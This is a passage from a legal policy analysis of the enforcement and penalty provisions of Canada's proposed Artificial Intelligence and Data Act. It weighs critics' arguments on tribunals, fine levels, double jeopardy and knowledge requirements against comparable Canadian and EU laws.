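Yuka Sai, a lawyer with the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, objected that a tribunal would delay enforcement. Large companies can afford another round of proceedings, and people may continue to be harmed in the meantime. A speaker defending the CPPA's tribunal in committee evidence on openparliament.ca replied that it would defer to the Commissioner and that its decisions would be final, which would stop a large company from dragging out the case. But Sookman objected to more or less these features. A tribunal that defers heavily and allows no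 further appeal will be faster but will correct fewer mistakes. For AIDA, the delay would have mattered less if a stop order stayed in force while the tribunal considered the penalty.

Bill C-36, the 2026 privacy bill, has no such tribunal, which DLA Piper (2026) thinks may speed up enforcement. A company could dispute the new privacy commissioner's findings before the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Department of Justice Canada says the company could then appeal certain decisions, including penalties and orders, to the Federal Court. This is close to the right of appeal Sookman wanted for orders under AIDA, although the privacy commissioner would be a member of the commission that reviews the findings.

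### Scassa's critique of the oversight scheme

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was also troubled by the missing safeguards. In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), she pointed out that nobody knew who would impose the penalties, what procedural protections would exist or who would hear appeals. She criticised the lack of separation between making the rules and enforcing them. In an earlier blog post, which Sookman quoted, she compared the scheme to a rough draft on a cocktail napkin.

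However, Scassa was at least as worried that AIDA would be enforced too little. The government called its approach "agile", but she argued that agile regulation needs a regulator that can experiment, measure the results and adapt. AIDA left this to a minister and moved the difficult decisions into regulations that might never appear. Her example was Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, whose right for individuals to sue had still not taken effect twelve years later. If the regulations under section 29 had been delayed in the same way, there would have been no administrative penalties to appeal.

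Scassa also noticed that section 17 covered "harm" but not "biased output", which the bill defined separately, so the minister might have been unable to stop a system that discriminated. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because people who lose a job or a loan to discrimination often suffer economic or psychological harm too. Sookman thought the omission might be deliberate, since human rights commissions could already deal with discrimination, but he admitted that the bill was too vague to tell. Scassa concluded that the government should scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation.

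## The fines and the criminal offences

AIDA had two groups of offences, one for companies that failed in their regulatory duties and one for more serious conduct, such as training a model on stolen personal information.

### What prosecutors would have had to prove

Section 30 made it an offence to breach any of the duties in sections 6 to 12, which included keeping records, reducing risks and publishing a description of a high-impact system. Obstructing the minister or an auditor, or giving them false or misleading information, was also an offence. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law. Larkspur would have committed an offence just by leaving its safety measures out of the public description of its fall-detection software.

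Larkspur could still have avoided a conviction by proving due diligence, meaning it had taken all reasonable care to prevent the breach. It would also have been liable for an employee's offence unless it proved that the employee had acted without its knowledge or consent.

Sections 38 and 39 required a guilty state of mind. Section 38 applied to anyone who possessed or used personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came, directly or indirectly, from an offence. That offence could have taken place abroad, as long as the same act would have been an offence in Canada. Section 39 covered people who made a dangerous or fraudulent system available, but only if its use then caused harm, so a reckless release that hurt nobody would not have been an offence under that section.

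| Offence | State of mind | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty, obstruction or false information (s. 30) | No proof of knowledge needed; due diligence is a defence | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | A fine set by the court; no prison |
| Using illegally obtained personal information (s. 38) | Knowing or believing that it came from an offence | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | A fine set by the court, five years less a day in prison, or both |
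| Making available a system that causes serious injury or substantial property damage (s. 39(a)) | Knowing that such harm is likely, or being reckless about it | As for s. 38 | As for s. 38 |
| Making available a system that causes substantial economic loss (s. 39(b)) | Intending to defraud the public and cause the loss | As for s. 38 | As for s. 38 |

These maximums would have applied to prosecution by indictment, the more serious procedure. On summary conviction, the simpler one, a company would have faced fines of up to $5 million or 2% of revenue under section 30, and up to $20 million or 4% under sections 38 and 39. Individuals would have faced fines of up to $50,000 under section 30. Under sections 38 and 39, they would have faced a fine of up to $100,000, up to two years less a day in prison, or both.

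### How the maximums would have worked

Sookman's table of penalties joins the two amounts with "and", as if a court could have added $10 million to 3% of revenue. The Government of Canada's text of the bill sets each maximum at "the greater of" the two, and Charland and colleagues describe the maximums the same way. The slip matters most for a mid-sized company. If revenue is about $333 million, 3% equals $10 million, so adding the amounts would double the maximum. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, adding them would raise the maximum only from $300 million to $310 million.

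Under section 30, the maximum fine was a fixed $10 million for any company with revenue below $333 million. If Larkspur had revenue of $5 million, it could have been fined $10 million, twice its annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could have been fined $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. Under sections 38 and 39, the maximum was a fixed sum for companies with revenue below $500 million and a percentage of revenue for those above it. It would have been $25 million for Larkspur and $500 million for the larger company.

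Courts rarely impose the maximum, and the Criminal Code requires a judge sentencing an organization to consider the effect on its survival and its employees' jobs. Larkspur would have been very unlikely to pay $10 million for an incomplete web page. But AIDA had no sentencing guidance of its own and its regulations had not been written, so a small company had little besides the maximum to judge its risk by.

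The bill may also have set the maximum fine too low for some large multinationals. It based the maximum on the revenue of the "person" convicted and did not mention parent companies or corporate groups. If prosecutors had convicted only a multinational's small Canadian subsidiary, its lawyers could have argued that the maximum was $10 million.

### Sookman's comparison with product safety law

Sookman asked why the government would punish offences under AIDA so much more harshly than offences under existing safety laws. He mainly compared AIDA with the *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* (2010) (CCPSA), which covers goods such as toys and household appliances. The table below reproduces his comparison of maximum fines for organizations on indictment, with the AIDA amounts corrected and one missing row added.

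| Act | Offence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Illegally obtained information; harmful systems (ss. 38–39) | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| AIDA | Breach of duty; obstruction; false information (s. 30) | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| CCPSA | Most breaches (s. 41(1)) | $5 million |
| CCPSA (not in Sookman's table) | Knowing or reckless breaches, and any breach of four named sections (s. 41(3)) | No fixed limit |
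| Hazardous Products Act | Any breach (s. 28(1)) | $5 million |
| Food and Drugs Act | General offence (s. 31) | $5,000 |
| Food and Drugs Act | Food (s. 31.1) | $250,000 |
| Food and Drugs Act | Therapeutic products (s. 31.2) | $5 million |
| Food and Drugs Act | False statements to the minister about therapeutic products, or causing a serious risk of injury (s. 31.4) | No fixed limit |

Sookman concluded that AIDA's fines were neither technologically neutral nor proportionate, since consumer products and drugs can also injure and kill people. He was right that AIDA was harsher for ordinary breaches. The maximum fine under section 30 was at least double the CCPSA's. The gap was much wider on summary conviction, where a company faces up to $250,000 for a first ordinary breach of the CCPSA, while the maximum under AIDA would have been at least $5 million.

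The missing row matters for serious misconduct. A manufacturer that knowingly or recklessly breaks the CCPSA faces a fine with no upper limit on indictment, while AIDA would have capped the fine for a company that recklessly released a dangerous AI system. Section 41(3) of the CCPSA allows a fine of $500 million, though a court might never impose one. Sookman's row on the Food and Drugs Act also shows an unlimited fine for causing a serious risk of injury. AIDA therefore did not treat AI more harshly in every case than products that can kill.

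Individuals also would have faced lighter penalties under section 30 than under the CCPSA, which allows up to two years in prison even for an ordinary breach. Sookman's table left out prison terms because it covered only organizations.

### Privacy law and the EU's AI Act as yardsticks

AIDA looks extreme compared with the privacy law now in force. Under the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), companies can commit an offence only by knowingly breaching one of a few provisions or by obstructing the Privacy Commissioner, and the maximum fine is $100,000. But the government was trying to replace this law partly because its enforcement was weak.

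AIDA's amounts matched those in the CPPA, but AIDA attached the lower maximum to a criminal conviction that needed no proof of knowledge, while the CPPA used it for administrative penalties. The CPPA kept prosecution for a short list of offences, several of which First Reference, a Canadian compliance publisher, describes as "knowingly" breaking the rules. This comparison supports Sookman on the mental element, but it does little to show whether the amounts were reasonable, since the same government chose both sets. ISED called the CPPA's maximum fines the highest in the G7, according to The Logic's *Ottawa takes second shot at overhauling Canada's consumer privacy laws*.

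The EU's AI Act is probably the fairest comparison because it regulates the same technology. As adopted in 2024, it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties on high-risk systems, and up to €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups.

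For a large company, AIDA's 3% was therefore the same as the EU's rate for comparable breaches. But Larkspur, with revenue of €5 million, would face a fine of at most €150,000 in the EU for such a breach, compared with $10 million under AIDA. The EU's fines are administrative, whereas AIDA would at least have given Larkspur a criminal trial first, with proof beyond reasonable doubt that the breach had occurred. But a conviction carries more stigma than an administrative fine.

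Later Canadian bills also base penalties on revenue. Bill C-34, on social media and chatbots, proposes administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue and criminal fines of up to $20 million or 5%, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

### Deterring large companies without ruining small ones

The case for high fines is that a large company may pay a low one and carry on. This concern helped produce the CCPSA's $5 million maximum. Mondaq's *Letting the punishment fit the crime* explains that an earlier version of that act, Bill C-52, proposed the same fine partly because the public thought some businesses treated the existing penalties as a "cost of doing business". A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $5 million in a little over four hours. A fine set as a percentage may not be enough either. In an exchange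 recorded on openparliament.ca, Liberal MP Tony Van Bynen asked an official how the government would stop a global company from accepting a 3% privacy penalty and continuing as before.

Sookman acknowledged that the government might want very high fines to threaten foreign multinationals, but he replied that the same fines would threaten Canadian start-ups and could influence where companies chose to develop and sell AI. He also quoted the writer Stephen Marche, who thought the real problem was the combination of vague terms and severe punishments. In a separate exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, another MP told the committee that industry was uneasy about the criminal liability and the lack of detail.

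The concern about start-ups is reasonable, but the risk that they would leave is harder to judge. A company that moved to San Francisco and kept selling to Canadians would have made its system available in international trade, so AIDA would still have applied. It could have avoided the Act only by giving up its Canadian customers, which a start-up that sold mostly abroad might have been willing to do.

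Sookman proposed bringing AIDA's fines into line with the CCPSA's. For an ordinary breach, this would have cut the maximum from $300 million to $5 million for the $10 billion company, but only from $10 million to $5 million for Larkspur, which could still have been fined a full year's revenue. The EU's rule for small companies would have helped Larkspur far more without weakening the deterrent for large companies. Sookman suggested exempting small and medium-sized companies from some of AIDA's duties, but he did not propose a lower maximum fine for them.

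Small companies can also do serious harm. Denham reminded the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, was a small business. She thought a company's obligations should depend more on the amount and sensitivity of the data it handles than on its size. Her argument is stronger against exempting small companies from the rules than against giving them smaller fines, since a fine of €150,000 can already hurt a company of Larkspur's size.

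Denham preferred orders to fines and gave an example from her time in office. A British government department had illegally collected voice recordings to identify people, and she ordered it to delete them and start again. Other departments learned the lesson quickly, she said. She added that the US Federal Trade Commission has used similar powers in several cases. Such an order can stop a company from using models trained on illegally collected data, which may cost it more than a fine.

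Denham was talking about privacy enforcement and could not remember whether the CPPA included such a power. Sookman replied that section 93(2) let the Privacy Commissioner order a company to comply with the act or stop breaking it, which he believed would cover deletion. AIDA gave the minister partly similar powers to issue stop orders and to require measures after an audit, which might have included deleting training data. But a company that had used stolen data in a harmless product would not have met the test for a stop order, so some cases would still have required a fine.

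### One mistake under two acts

Sookman also complained of "double jeopardy", mainly because AIDA and the CPPA both dealt with data from which a company had removed people's identities. Suppose Larkspur removes the names and addresses from recordings made in customers' homes and uses the recordings to train its software. It has no rules for handling this data, and its managers then let an engineer match the recordings to customers again.

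Re-identifying people in this way could have been an offence under section 75 of the CPPA, with a fine of up to $25 million. Section 6 of AIDA required measures for the anonymization and use of data, so the missing rules could have led to another fine of up to $10 million. Sookman gave these two amounts, along with the matching percentages of revenue, as the theoretical total. But he also thought section 38 of AIDA would cover the use of illegally re-identified information. If he was right, Larkspur's theoretical maximum would have been $60 million.

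Sookman was mistaken in writing that section 38 would also cover information that a company had failed to de-identify properly under section 74 of the CPPA. Section 38 covered only information that came from an offence, and Charland and colleagues do not list a breach of section 74 among the CPPA's offences, so poor de-identification alone would not have been enough.

This overlap is also different from constitutional double jeopardy. Section 11(h) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms prevents the state from trying people again for an offence after they have been finally acquitted, or convicted and punished. It does not prevent Parliament from creating two offences that the same conduct can breach. The Supreme Court's 1974 *Kienapple* ruling gives some further protection by preventing multiple convictions for essentially the same wrong. That might have helped Larkspur if prosecutors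 had charged it under both section 75 and section 38. It would probably not have helped with section 6, since having no rules for data is a different wrong from re-identifying customers.

The bill placed some limits on overlapping liability. Section 29(3) of AIDA prohibited both penalizing and prosecuting a company for the same act. The CPPA barred a penalty once a prosecution had begun "for the act or omission" in question, wording that may have covered a prosecution under AIDA. But neither provision clearly prevented two prosecutions, or administrative penalties under both acts. Sookman's broader concern was therefore sound, even if "double jeopardy" was the wrong term for it.

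Sookman proposed removing AIDA's rules on anonymized data because the CPPA already dealt with the subject. This would have removed one possible charge against Larkspur, but it would also have left a gap, because the CPPA did not apply to data that met its strict definition of anonymization, while section 6 of AIDA also covered how companies used such data afterwards. A narrower solution would have been to extend section 29(3) so that proceedings under one act prevented proceedings under the other for the same conduct. The extension could also have covered the CCPSA, which he noted might apply to consumer products containing AI.

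In his June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, Sookman wrote that the minister's amendments had addressed none of his criticisms about conflicting rules on anonymization, double jeopardy and harsh penalties. This may be too sweeping on anonymization. Section 6 of the original bill contained the duty on anonymized data, but the paper quotes a new section 6 that would have required companies to tell people when they were communicating with an AI system. If the amendments deleted the original duty instead of moving it, they removed a large part of the overlap, although section 38 could still have applied to re-identified information.

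The 2026 privacy bill, C-36, avoids this conflict because it has no AI act alongside it. It also relaxes the definition of anonymized data. The CPPA required companies to ensure that nobody could identify a person from the data, but C-36 requires only that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk" of this, as Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) shows.

### What a knowledge requirement would have changed

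Sookman's last remedy was to require that every criminal offence be committed knowingly. This would have changed section 30 the most, because prosecutors would have had to prove that Larkspur knew about the breach, and Larkspur would no longer have had to prove that it took reasonable care. It would also have narrowed section 39(a), which covered recklessness. A company that suspected its system might seriously injure people and released it anyway could have escaped conviction unless prosecutors proved it knew such harm was likely. The change would have made little difference to section 39(b), which already required intent. It would also have made little difference to section 38, unless Parliament had removed the word "believing" from that section.

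Sookman has a good argument about section 30. Many of the duties concerned paperwork, the rules were new, and a criminal conviction is a serious consequence for an honest mistake. But requiring proof of knowledge could also have rewarded companies for not checking whether the duties applied to them. Section 7 required a company to assess whether its system was high-impact, and a company that skipped the assessment could have said it did not know that the other duties applied. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the company suspected the truth and chose not to check. The due diligence defence deals with this better, because a company that made no effort to find out cannot show that it took reasonable care.

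The proposal also conflicts with Sookman's wish to follow the CCPSA, which punishes ordinary breaches without proof of knowledge, allows a due diligence defence, and sets much higher penalties for knowing or reckless breaches. AIDA could have used the same structure, with a modest maximum fine for careless breaches of section 30 and a percentage of revenue for deliberate or reckless ones. Larkspur would then have faced a smaller fine for an honest mistake, while a large company that deliberately ignored the rules could still have faced a large one.
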